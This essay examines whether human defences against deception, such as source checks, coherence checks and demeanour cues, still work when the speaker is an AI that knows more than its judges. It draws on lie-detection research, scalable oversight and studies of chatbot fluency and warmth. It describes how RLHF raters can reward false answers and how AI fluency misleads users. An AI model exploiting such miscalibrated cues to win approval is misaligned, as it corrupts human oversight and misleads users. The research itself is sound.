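# Whether human defences against deception work on AI systems that know more than their judges

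## What epistemic vigilance is and what transfer to an AI would require

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental mechanisms people use to guard against misinformation from others. The standard account, *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), surveys work in philosophy, linguistics, psychology and the social sciences, and argues that humans have several such mechanisms, some aimed at the speaker and some at the message. The evidence concerned people talking to people. Many people now put their questions to language models, which on some subjects know more than the person asking. The companies that build these models also depend on human judgement to tell good answers from bad ones. It therefore matters which defences still separate true claims from false ones when the speaker is a machine, and which worked only because the speaker was a person.

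Sperber and colleagues start from a conflict of interest. A listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener and does best by choosing whichever message produces it, true or false. The two aims often coincide, as when parents teach their children, but if dishonest speakers could do unlimited damage, listening would do people more harm than good. Because people nonetheless talk constantly and rely on what they hear, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must calibrate their trust well enough to benefit from communication on average, and that this ability probably evolved alongside the ability to communicate. This is an inference about what must be true, and they call several of their assumptions rather speculative.

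"Epistemic Vigilance" makes an argument that depends at one step on the speaker being human. It does not treat incompetence alone as much of a worry, because human speakers and listeners come from one population, so they make mistakes at about the same rate, and a speaker often has information that the listener lacks. It argues that vigilance is indispensable because speakers may be dishonest. But an AI system does not come from the same population as its listeners. It may be far more competent than they are on one question and oddly incompetent on the next, so listeners cannot use their own error rate to estimate the system's.

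Trust and vigilance are not opposites on this account. Sperber and colleagues compare conversation to a walk down a crowded street. Pedestrians pass within inches of strangers without hesitation, and they can do so because everyone is tracking everyone else's path, mostly without noticing, and pays closer attention when somebody lurches. Vigilance towards speech likewise runs at a low level alongside comprehension and rises when something looks wrong. It also helps to keep speakers honest, since a lie is less tempting when the audience may catch it. (A deterrent of that kind presupposes a speaker with something to lose.)

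### Checking the speaker and checking the message

The *source check* judges a claim by who makes it. A reliable informant must be competent, which means having real information on the matter, and benevolent, which means intending to share it with this particular audience. Both vary with the topic and the occasion. Joan, for example, may be a good guide to Japanese prints but not to one she is selling. Judging every speaker this finely takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form very fast. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. Those ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. However, speed and consistency are not evidence of accuracy, and people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's demeanour.

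A speaker's record is a better guide, and even small children use it. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before, and by age four children can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information. Using a record requires *source memory*, the ability to recall where a belief or idea came from. If vigilance theory is right, people should remember the source of a message better when the message clashes with their beliefs, because they may want to reconsider it. *The mind's meta-data* (Mermelstein, 2021) tested this in seven experiments with 1,681 participants, who read stories from different speakers and later matched the ideas in them to whoever had told them. They matched counterintuitive ideas more accurately than ordinary ones. This is imperfect evidence for vigilance theory. The advantage also covered places and dates, and although one experiment found it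 only for incoming messages, the attempt to replicate that pattern found it for outgoing messages too. Some of the effect may come from people thinking harder about strange things.

The remaining mechanisms deal with the message. Comparing a new claim with everything one believes would take too long, but Sperber and colleagues point out that listeners already do part of this comparison in understanding a sentence. They call up a few background beliefs that make it relevant, and they draw inferences from the sentence and those beliefs together. If an inference contradicts something they believe, they come to doubt the claim with little extra effort.

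In their example, you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is only 22. Thinking about Gil brings to mind your belief that he is a doctor, and then your belief that medical training takes so many years that almost nobody qualifies by 22. These beliefs conflict with what Lucy said. You are too sure of the one about training to give it up, so either Lucy is wrong about his age or you were wrong about his job. Your choice depends on how much you trust Lucy and how sure you were about Gil's job. If a drunk in the street had told you Gil's age, you would ignore it, but if Gil himself had told you, you would probably stop thinking of him as a doctor. Your trust in a speaker therefore affects whether you accept a claim, and an implausible claim can make you trust the speaker less.

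Sperber and colleagues call all this "coherence checking". Two operations travel under that name, and they make different demands on the listener. A *plausibility check* tests a claim against what the listener already believes, as with Gil. A *coherence check* tests whether the parts of a message agree with one another and whether its conclusion follows from its reasons. Someone who knows no medicine cannot tell whether a dose is right, yet may still notice that the dose on page one differs from the dose on page three. Between two friends gossiping about Gil the distinction hardly matters. It matters a good deal when the speaker knows far more than the listener, because the plausibility check runs on the listener's stock of knowledge while the coherence check draws mainly on the text. (Only mainly: following an argument takes knowledge too.)

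### Arguments for doubtful listeners

A listener's vigilance makes persuasion harder for honest speakers as well as for liars. In another of the paper's examples, Andy remarks to Barbara that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks Steve has a new one, but instead of contradicting Andy, she mentions that Steve keeps going to New York. Andy accepts this, either because he has noticed it too or because he has no reason to doubt her on it. He then sees what it suggests and moves towards a conclusion that he would have rejected on her word alone.

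Sperber and his co-author Hugo Mercier built a general theory on cases like this one, the argumentative theory of reasoning. It holds that the main function of reasoning is social. Speakers use it to produce arguments that will convince a vigilant audience, and listeners use it to evaluate those arguments so that they change their minds only when they should. The more usual view is that reasoning helps individuals correct their intuitions and make better decisions on their own. Sperber and Mercier's chief evidence is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for reasons that support one's own side, which is expected if reasoning serves to persuade but would be a strange and persistent defect if it served only to find the truth. The bias can even save work when people who disagree both want the right answer, because each side gathers the case for its own view and inspects the case for the other.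 When nobody disagrees, it makes people overconfident and pushes like-minded groups to extremes.

This theory is interesting for AI because an argument allows a listener to accept a claim without trusting the speaker. Sperber and colleagues quote the philosopher Paul Grice: "The premises, not trust in U, are supposed to do the work", where U is the speaker. That would be very useful with a speaker whose motives nobody can inspect. But the listener still has to trust the speaker's choice of premises. Suppose that Steve's mother lives in New York and Barbara leaves this out. Everything she has said is true and her inference from it is reasonable, but she has still misled Andy. He could find out by asking someone else who knows Steve. If Barbara is his only source, checking her argument for coherence will not reveal the omission.

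### Do people believe first and doubt later?

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, had defended Spinoza's much less flattering view of the listener. On this view, people accept a statement in the act of understanding it, and rejecting it is a further step that takes time and attention. They compare the mind to a library that labels only its fiction, so that an unlabelled novel passes for fact until somebody reads it. Descartes held instead that people can understand a statement without accepting or rejecting it and decide afterwards, as if the library labelled both fact and fiction.

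The two accounts predict the same result once people have finished judging a statement, so Gilbert and colleagues interrupted the judging. Thirty-five students at the University of Texas believed that they were learning Hopi vocabulary. A screen showed them 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor" (the "Hopi" words were nonsense), most of them followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. If people hold statements neutrally until they have judged them, the interruption should reduce accuracy equally for true and false statements. The students later identified 55% of the false statements correctly without an interruption and 35% with one. For true statements the figures were 55% and 58%.

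A second study used smiling faces instead of sentences and found the same asymmetry, even when the experimenters announced beforehand that a smile was fake. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone found that distracted participants let false information about a criminal defendant influence the sentence they recommended. If belief generally works this way, vigilance is an optional step that listeners skip when they are busy.

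Sperber and colleagues reply that the Hopi materials gave participants no reason to be vigilant, because nothing follows from learning that a monishna is not a star. They cite experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), which resembled Gilbert's but used statements that were informative even when false. Being told that "Patrick is a good father" is false suggests many things about Patrick. Automatic acceptance did not appear with statements of this kind. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, also conclude from Hasson and colleagues' work that the Hopi statements are unusual because they are informative only when true.

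Prior knowledge also matters. In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) repeated the tone procedure with 36 students and statements about the real world. People have firm beliefs about some of these statements ("Soft soap is edible") and mostly guess about others ("Tooth paste contains sulfur"). When students had to guess, distraction cut correct answers on false statements from 55% to 45%, much as Gilbert would predict. When they had firm beliefs, the drop from 83% to 79% was not statistically significant. In a further experiment, participants judged only whether words were spelled correctly, yet false statements still interfered with their "yes" responses. People seem to check plausibility even when the task doesn't require it. *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, a conference abstract by Vorms, Harris and Hahn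 (2019), reported that the Gilbert effect reverses for implausible statements, with people mistaking true ones for false.

The believe-first view still has defenders. In their forthcoming chapter *Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum object that critics tend to compare Gilbert's results with studies that leave out the distraction, which is what causes the effect. Nadarevic and Bell's experiment is open to this objection. Its 208 participants remembered "true" and "false" labels on advertising claims equally well, but nobody distracted them. Richter and colleagues did distract their participants. So did Nadarevic and Erdfelder in a 2019 paper, whose title reports that load weakened memory for "true" feedback, the opposite of what Gilbert's model predicts. Porot and Mandelbaum also point out that repetition can raise people's truth ratings even for "The Earth is a perfect square".

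Mercier has gone on to argue that people are hard to fool, while Porot and Mandelbaum think they are easy to fool. But Porot and Mandelbaum accept that people have a mechanism for rejecting implausible or poorly sourced claims, and they regard vigilance as a complement to their own model. The remaining dispute is about how often that mechanism runs and how much effort it takes. On the present evidence, it seems to run readily when listeners know something about the subject and care whether the claim is false. When they know little, distraction still lets false statements through, and people who consult a better-informed machine usually know little about the subject. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* applies Gilbert's model to people looking up symptoms online, often in a hurry and under stress.

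### When a check transfers to an AI

A *superhuman interlocutor* is a conversation partner that knows, or can work out, more than its judge about the matter in question. The term is relative, so a system may be superhuman on tax law to a schoolteacher but not to a tax lawyer. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It is needed partly because *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that human raters approve, and raters may approve false answers or reject true ones when their checks fail.

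Whether a check works can be put in terms of probability. A *cue* is any observable feature, such as fluency or hesitation, that a listener takes as evidence of reliability or unreliability. Its *likelihood ratio* is

P(cue given a reliable claim) / P(cue given an unreliable claim),

and by Bayes' rule the odds that a claim is right, once the listener has noticed the cue, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. People seem to reason in roughly this way about advice. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in language models, cites work by Oktar and colleagues in which an optimal Bayesian model best captured how much weight people give an adviser. It also cites a gap that Fang and colleagues found: listeners do not guard against speakers who exploit the inferences that they expect a listener to draw.

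Suppose that four out of five of an acquaintance's claims on some subject are right, so the odds that any one of them is right are 4 to 1. She hesitates over one in ten of her right claims and four in ten of her wrong ones, and delivers the rest fluently. Hesitation is therefore 0.25 times as likely with a right claim as with a wrong one (0.1/0.4), and hearing it lowers the odds to 1 to 1. Fluent delivery is 1.5 times as likely with a right claim (0.9/0.6), and raises the odds to 6 to 1. Now suppose a machine is just as accurate but delivers every claim fluently. Its fluency is equally likely whether a claim is right or wrong, a ratio of 1, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1. A listener who applies the acquaintance's ratio of 1.5 will raise them to 6 to 1 without evidence.

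A check *transfers* if it still separates true from false claims when the speaker is an AI. For that to happen, the cue it relies on must be present in AI output, the cue's likelihood ratio must still be well above or well below 1, and the judge must be able to read the cue.

Presence is the easiest of these to settle. Written text has no voice, so people can't check it for a vocal tremor.

The likelihood ratio needs more care because it describes a cue in a particular population of speakers. Someone has to measure it again for AI systems, and possibly for each new generation of them. A cue can also become less informative without any deceit. When a friend's claim contradicts one of your firm beliefs, the friend is usually wrong, so the contradiction is good evidence against the claim. A speaker who knows far more than you do will often contradict you and be right, because many of your beliefs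 on the subject are wrong. Contradiction then accompanies true claims as well as false ones, which moves its likelihood ratio towards 1.

Readability depends on the judge. A gap in a mathematical proof is about as strong a cue as there can be, because a sound proof never has one, but it is useless to a person who cannot follow the proof. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, borrows two terms from signal detection theory that help to describe this. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells sound output from unsound, and the *criterion* is the person's threshold for trusting a claim. A judge who merely grows more suspicious raises the criterion without changing sensitivity, and so accepts fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

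Nadarevic and Bell found something similar, though they tested memory rather than judgement. They told one group that most of the advertising claims were true and the other that most were false. When people forgot whether a claim had been labelled true or false and had to guess, the first group guessed "true" about two times in three and the second about one time in four. Telling the second group that most claims were false did not improve their memory of which ones had which label.

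Kubsch counts a reader as well calibrated if they trust a claim because nothing they know contradicts it, even if the claim turns out to be wrong. That standard is fair for a student but too lenient for someone who supervises an AI system, where what matters is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right. A judge can make faultless use of everything they know and still have a high false positive rate, and in RLHF the model then learns from the judge's mistakes.

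## How well people detect deception by other people

If a check barely works between people, there is little reason to expect it to work on an AI system. The check that people trust most is probably demeanour, since they expect a liar's face, voice or manner to give him away. American courts trust it too. Bond and DePaulo (2006) note in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* that the courts exclude polygraphs and deception experts, but instruct jurors to consider each witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

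Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 published and unpublished reports on how well people detect lies, covering 24,483 judges. They left out studies that trained the judges, let them use a polygraph or had them judge people they already knew. In a typical experiment, 41 people watched or heard 16 short messages, each from a different stranger, and about half of the messages were lies. On average, the judges classified 54% of messages correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best group in the literature scored 73%, and fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%.

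Judges tended to err towards belief. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 48% of the lies, so they accepted about 52% of the lies as true. Treated as a cue, a verdict of "true" has a likelihood ratio of 1.17, meaning it is 1.17 times as likely for a truth as for a lie. If a statement is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, that verdict raises the chance that it is true from 50% to 54%. A verdict of "lie" is about equally strong evidence that the statement is false.

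Bond and DePaulo argue that people do have some ability to detect lies. Relative to the variation among judges, the difference in how honest truths and lies seem is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. But 54% accuracy is little help to a juror who has to decide whether a particular witness is lying. Groups of judges also differed more in suspicion than in skill. Those that caught more lies tended to disbelieve more truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths had a correlation of −0.53), as expected if groups vary in how readily they call a statement a lie but not in how well they can tell lies from truths.

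Seeing the speaker hardly helps people detect lies. People who watched silent video judged correctly 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who only heard the speaker and 54% for those who did both. In experiments that compared the media directly, people who read a transcript did better than people who watched silent video, and about as well as people who saw and heard the speaker. The lack of a face and a voice in written AI output is therefore a smaller handicap for a judge than one might expect.

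### Why training helps so little

*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compares two explanations for why people often fail to detect lies. People may look for the wrong cues, in which case they could be taught better ones, or liars may give off too few cues for anyone to read.

Much of what people believe about liars is false. A survey covering 75 countries found that people across cultures believe liars avert their gaze, but liars don't. Yet people don't seem to rely much on this stereotype when judging whether someone is lying. The philosopher Joseph Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition* (2023), quotes a review in which the correlation between lack of eye contact and listeners' verdicts had a magnitude of only 0.15. An impression of incompetence was far more strongly correlated with judgements of deception, at 0.59 in Hartwig and Bond's analysis.

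The shortage of cues looks like the bigger obstacle. A large review by DePaulo and colleagues (2003) found very few behaviours that reliably accompany lying, and even those had small effects. Training can't do much with such weak cues, and Sánchez and colleagues (2021) report only limited gains from teaching people to watch behaviour.

Training can even reduce accuracy. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an experiment in which trained participants were less accurate than untrained ones and more confident. Experienced detectives who watched the same interviews were no more accurate than students, but they were more confident and more often mistook truthful people for liars. Bond and DePaulo suggest that such errors occur because observers expect liars to look tormented, and people who badly want to be believed can look tormented whether or not they are lying. Viewers of silent video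 judged speakers truthful 47% of the time when the speakers had a strong motive to convince, and 54% of the time when they did not.

### Belief as the default

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains these results with *truth-default theory*. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, a summary of some thirty years of research, he writes that people normally presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This presumption is efficient because most people rarely lie and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. Levine (2022) also claims that speakers tell the truth unless they have a motive to deceive.

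Levine explains the consistent accuracy rate of about 54% by proposing that a small number of people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, while everyone else lies well enough. Some people also seem honest, and for most of them this has little to do with whether they are. Seeing a speaker questioned makes observers more inclined to believe the answers, but doesn't by itself help them judge those answers more accurately. Questions chosen to draw out diagnostic information do improve accuracy. Street's rival account, the "adaptive lie detector", holds that people who lack good cues make a sensible guess from what they know of the situation. The two accounts have much the same practical implication for listeners, which is that believing a speaker is usually a good bet.

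How good a bet depends on how many lies there are. Levine and his colleague Hee Sun Park put this in a simple model:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies).

At the accuracy rates Bond and DePaulo report, judges who hear nine truths for every lie would be right 60% of the time, while a person who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Experiments in which half the statements are lies therefore understate how well trust works in ordinary life.

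### How lies come to light

Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and how they discovered it. Only about 2% credited the liar's behaviour alone. More often, they had heard from a third party, found physical evidence, noticed a conflict with something they already knew, or got a confession. Most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives, and the students often discovered the lie weeks or months later. Sánchez and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of four such studies, in which 82% of the indicators people named were something other than the liar's behaviour. However, *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020) did not find this pattern.

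These studies leave out lies that were never discovered, because nobody can recall them. They also cover how people finally discovered a lie, rather than what first made them suspicious. When researchers asked students how they had come to *suspect* a lie, 43% mentioned the liar's behaviour, compared with 1% of those asked how they had discovered one. Odd behaviour may prompt someone to ask other people, whose answers then confirm the lie.

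### Knowing the situation and the motive

Judges are more accurate when they have some contextual information, as we would expect if people catch lies by comparing them with other information. Sánchez and colleagues report that across eight experiments by Blair and colleagues (2010), judges were right 57% of the time when they had only behaviour to go on and 75% of the time when they also knew something about the context.

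Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, tested motive as a cue to deception, using an incentive that predicted who would lie. In one experiment, judges who saw only the speakers' behaviour scored 51%, those who also knew the incentives scored 76%, and those who knew only the incentives scored 97%. Watching the speakers evidently led judges to rely less on the incentives and more on behaviour, which was nearly useless as a cue. However, the researchers had designed the incentive to be predictive, and everyday motives seldom predict lying so well.

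Do people make sensible use of motives when the evidence is less lopsided? Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, worked out what an ideal listener would infer from a recommendation and compared people with it. In their model, a speaker who recommends an action *a* cares about

λ × (the listener's reward from *a*) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's reward from *a*),

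where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The listener reasons backwards from the recommendation. If the speaker stands to gain a lot, the gain is enough to explain the advice, and the advice becomes weaker evidence that the action is good for the listener. A high λ reduces this effect.

The first experiment had 626 American participants. In one scenario, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommends a credit card and receives a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated how likely the card was to be the better choice for them. Their average ratings across the 16 combinations had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's predictions. The correlation was 0.94 in a similar scenario about houses and 0.99 in one about medicines. Individual participants' ratings were noisier, with a mean correlation of 0.60.

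A much cruder rule, which subtracts how much the speaker stands to gain from how much he cares about the listener, fitted these ratings just as well. The second experiment, with 555 people, therefore had the speaker and listener gain together, for example by splitting the bonus. The crude rule still predicts that a bigger bonus will lower trust, while the ideal listener model predicts that it will raise trust. Participants' trust rose, and their average ratings again correlated with the model's at 0.96 in each scenario.

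This is impressive, but the study compared people's judgements with a rational inference, not with the truth. The scenarios specified who gained what, and the second experiment excluded 83 people who had not understood that the gains were shared. People seem to reason well about a motive once they know it, but finding out what it is may be harder.

### Two philosophers against vigilance

Michaelian (2012), in *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust*, argues that monitoring speakers does little to make testimony reliable. The measure that matters to a listener is the share of the statements she accepts that are true, which depends on both how honest speakers are and how well she filters their statements. Michaelian uses Park and Levine's assumption that listeners accept 78% of honest statements and catch 35% of lies. If 90% of statements are honest, a listener who accepts everything will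 have true beliefs 90% of the time. Filtering raises that to about 91.5%, but she also rejects 22% of the honest statements.

On this view testimony is reliable because speakers are mostly honest, and they are mostly honest because lying takes mental effort, makes most people feel guilty, and can ruin a reputation. Constant monitoring also has drawbacks, including the offence it gives, so Michaelian thinks that people accept what they are told by default and look harder only when something strikes them as odd. If so, the reliability of testimony depends mostly on the speakers.

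I think Michaelian gives too little weight to prior knowledge of the speaker and to later discovery. These may expose only a minority of lies, but liars lose their reputations only if somebody finds them out, so some of the honesty that makes monitoring look unnecessary depends on people checking afterwards. Some of it may also depend on speakers overestimating how well their audience can detect lies. *Why Don't People Lie More?* reports an experiment in which students at the University of California, San Diego recorded one true and one false video about the news, with an incentive to make both convincing. They expected viewers to believe the true videos 67% of the time and the false ones 51%, but viewers were not much better than chance at telling them apart.

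Shieber accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance is epistemic, and proposes that they monitor social status instead. Vigilance takes effort, so it must track something worth tracking. Lie-detection studies show that it doesn't track honesty, and Shieber argues that it doesn't track competence either. People's snap judgements of politicians' competence from photographs predict who wins elections, even when children make them, yet faces don't reveal intelligence. Monitoring status would explain why people are much keener to talk than to listen, which would be strange if their main aim were to gather information.

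Status surely matters in conversation, but the evidence here comes from photographs and brief clips of strangers, which leave out nearly everything that helps people judge honesty. Judges who knew the context or the incentives judged honesty rather well. Shieber has a strong case against relying on people's appearance, but a much weaker one against vigilance in general, which Sperber and colleagues think also includes checking the message.

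### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

Hugo Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that even people with vast resources mostly fail to persuade the public. Nazi radio propaganda increased antisemitism where it was already strong and backfired where it was weak. Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 49 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact on Americans' choices in general elections at about zero. Mercier concludes that propaganda works mainly when it tells people what they already believe or want to hear, and that people make more mistakes by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. This fits experiments on advice, in which people who see somebody else's estimate typically move about a third of the way towards it, although meeting in the middle would usually serve them better. Levy (2023) likewise argues in *It's Our Epistemic Environment,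 Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters* that fewer people believe clearly false things than talk of a "post-truth era" implies.

People lean towards belief in the laboratory and towards disbelief at election time because they are judging different kinds of statements. Bond and DePaulo's judges heard strangers talk about matters on which they mostly had no opinion and nothing to lose, whereas Mercier's voters heard politicians talk about matters on which they had already made up their minds. The voters therefore had many existing beliefs to check the statements against. People may have fewer when a machine knows the subject better than they do.

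Mercier's evidence is a stronger reply to the claim that people are gullible than to Michaelian and Shieber's arguments. Failed propaganda shows that people are hard to persuade, but it doesn't show that they can tell good messages from bad. A voter who throws away every leaflet unread, for example, avoids the lies in them but also misses the truths. Showing that people can tell the difference takes other evidence, such as the experiments on context and motive.

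### What the successes rest on

Demeanour accounts for very little of people's success at detecting deception. It gives away the occasional very bad liar, and it may prompt an inquiry, but other evidence has to settle the question. Knowing what the speaker stands to gain helps a listener far more.

A speaker's record is harder to assess. Knowing someone is not much use. Michaelian cites studies in which people were no better at catching lies from spouses and relatives than from strangers, possibly because someone who knows you also knows what you will believe. Michaelian also doubts that past honesty predicts future honesty, because lying depends so much on the situation. A record of being right is more promising, and Oktar and colleagues cite research showing that people are skilled at tracking it. Reputation is a second-hand record and deserves less trust. Sperber and colleagues concede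 that people often pass reputations on merely because others do.

Outside evidence exposes most of the lies that people remember discovering. Listeners who can never check a speaker's claims against such evidence also have no track record to consult, because a track record requires someone to find out eventually which claims were true.

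## Judging an AI by its fluency, confidence and apparent goodwill

Listeners who cannot look up a claim and have no record to consult must go by how the speaker comes across. Between people this is a poor test of honesty, though listeners do become suspicious of a speaker who seems incompetent. A chatbot rarely seems incompetent, because it answers within seconds in tidy prose, uses the right technical terms and stays polite.

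In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) argues that an AI's fluency, confidence and apparent goodwill may make people less vigilant without any deceit. He calls these qualities "honest non-signals" because the system really has them, but they lack the meaning they would have in a person. Someone who explains a hard subject fluently has usually had to learn it, whereas a language model writes just as fluently when the content is false. Patient help takes time and attention, so it suggests that a person cares, but a chatbot gives the same help to everybody with very little effort.

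People already discount some claims that take little effort to make, such as an advertiser's claim to sell the best mattress in the country. Maynard thinks they don't discount AI prose in the same way because it looks as if it took effort to write. It also responds to the particular question, which takes a person effort, and the reader sees no commission or election to be wary of. In an experiment described in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 gave more of these signs of effort and goodwill than human persuaders did. It wrote eight sentences for every two of theirs, used more long words, agreed with people more often and offered more pleasantries. People also found its conversations more pleasant.

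The lack of a visible motive doesn't by itself make advice reliable, though it seems the best of these cues because people reason sensibly about motives they know. In the formula that Oktar and colleagues use for advice, an adviser who gains nothing from any choice and gives no weight to the listener's reward has no reason to recommend one action over another, so the recommendation provides no evidence. Having no interests is different from having goodwill, but a user who sees no motive in a chatbot may assume it has goodwill. Maynard notes that the organisation behind the system may have interests even if the system has none.

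A little evidence suggests that people turn to AI because they distrust the alternatives. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations, from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. The students chose an AI 28% of the time and an adult 35% of the time, and those who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose the AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that AI seems more neutral or competent to such people. That is plausible, but the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

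Kubsch uses an argument close to Maynard's against Mercier's view that people are hard to fool. On this account, Mercier is right about human speakers because they are accountable for the cues they give. Someone who speaks confidently risks their reputation, has interests that others can weigh, and faces consequences over time if events don't bear out their confidence. Training a model to produce what readers prefer makes it sound just as confident without making it accountable. Kubsch concludes that people's vigilance is intact but "its cue ecology is broken".

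When a text has no speaker behind it, readers imagine one from its tone and their own ideas about experts, then judge whether to trust that imagined person. A reader who thinks of science as technical and certain will imagine an authority he has no standing to question, while a reader from a community that science has harmed may imagine a speaker who deserves suspicion.

This answers only part of Mercier's case. The voters he describes resisted propaganda largely because it clashed with what they already believed, a defence that does not depend on the speaker's reputation. Kubsch's argument undermines checks on the source, but readers who know enough can still check whether a claim is plausible.

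### What happens when a judge keeps the human likelihood ratio

Some invented figures show how large the error can be. Suppose that fluent delivery accompanies 80% of the reliable claims people make and 20% of the unreliable ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. If a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be right as wrong, hearing it delivered fluently should raise the probability that it is right to

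(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%.

Now suppose an AI is fluent in 98% of its reliable claims and 97% of its unreliable ones. The same calculation gives 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.97), or 50.3%, so the judge has learned almost nothing from the AI's fluency. A judge who still uses the human ratio will be 80% confident in the claim, which is about 30 points too high.

The error looks smaller with a more accurate system. If 95% of the AI's claims are right, the human ratio raises the judge's confidence to 98.7%, less than four points too high. But the judge then expects one wrong claim in 77, when the real figure is about one in 20. Anyone who uses that estimate to decide how many answers to inspect will inspect far too few.

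Judges would also overreact to the AI's clumsy answers. These make up 2% of its reliable claims and 3% of its unreliable ones, so a clumsy answer should lower a judge's confidence that a claim is reliable from 50% to 40%. A judge using the human ratio would lower it to 20%.

### Confidence that readers do not see

Maynard's argument assumes that a model's prose sounds about equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested something close to this by comparing two estimates of whether a model's answer was right. The first came from the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible continuation of a text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer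 was true and used the probability it gave to "true". The second estimate came from people who saw only the question and the model's answer with an explanation.

Steyvers and colleagues had 301 American participants each judge 40 answers. They measured how well the models' internal confidence and the participants' confidence in the answers separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60.

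On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-3.5 got only 55% right. The poor AUC is harder to explain this way, because someone who overrates every answer equally can still rate the right answers above the wrong ones.

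In a further experiment, the researchers had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Participants were less confident in answers when the model expressed doubt. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was.

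When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence followed accuracy more closely and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This complicates Maynard's claim that models have no native equivalent of the uncertainty that makes a person hesitate. These models had usable information about their own reliability, but their ordinary prose did not convey it. Developers could therefore make a model's wording a useful guide to its accuracy, at least while the internal probabilities remain accurate. The systems tested are several generations old, so researchers would have to measure the gap again for current ones.

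Better cues did not make the participants better at answering the questions. Most had no expertise in the subjects, and they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who have another source to consult.

### Friendly chatbots and wrong answers

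Warmth can raise trust even when the content is false. In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one prompt from a prepared set and received false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, cites an answer claiming that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People who got the more conversational version found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people are less likely to think of a conversational assistant as a machine, and so less likely to assume that it cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions.

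The experiment also compared ways of helping people to check. Some participants had no help, some saw a small icon warning of possible errors, some had to click a verification button before going on, and some could click one if they wished. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those given the choice did so. People who chose to click may already have had doubts, so the button may not have caused the whole difference in that group.

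Every answer in this experiment was false, so any drop in trust looks like a success, and a button that made people distrust everything would have done equally well. An experiment must include both good and bad answers to test whether people can tell them apart.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was warm for some and neutral for others. The chatbot gave right answers to three questions and wrong answers to the other three. Few people would know offhand, for example, whether dolphins or elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, but participants could use any other source they liked, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. They agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's,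 even though they could look things up.

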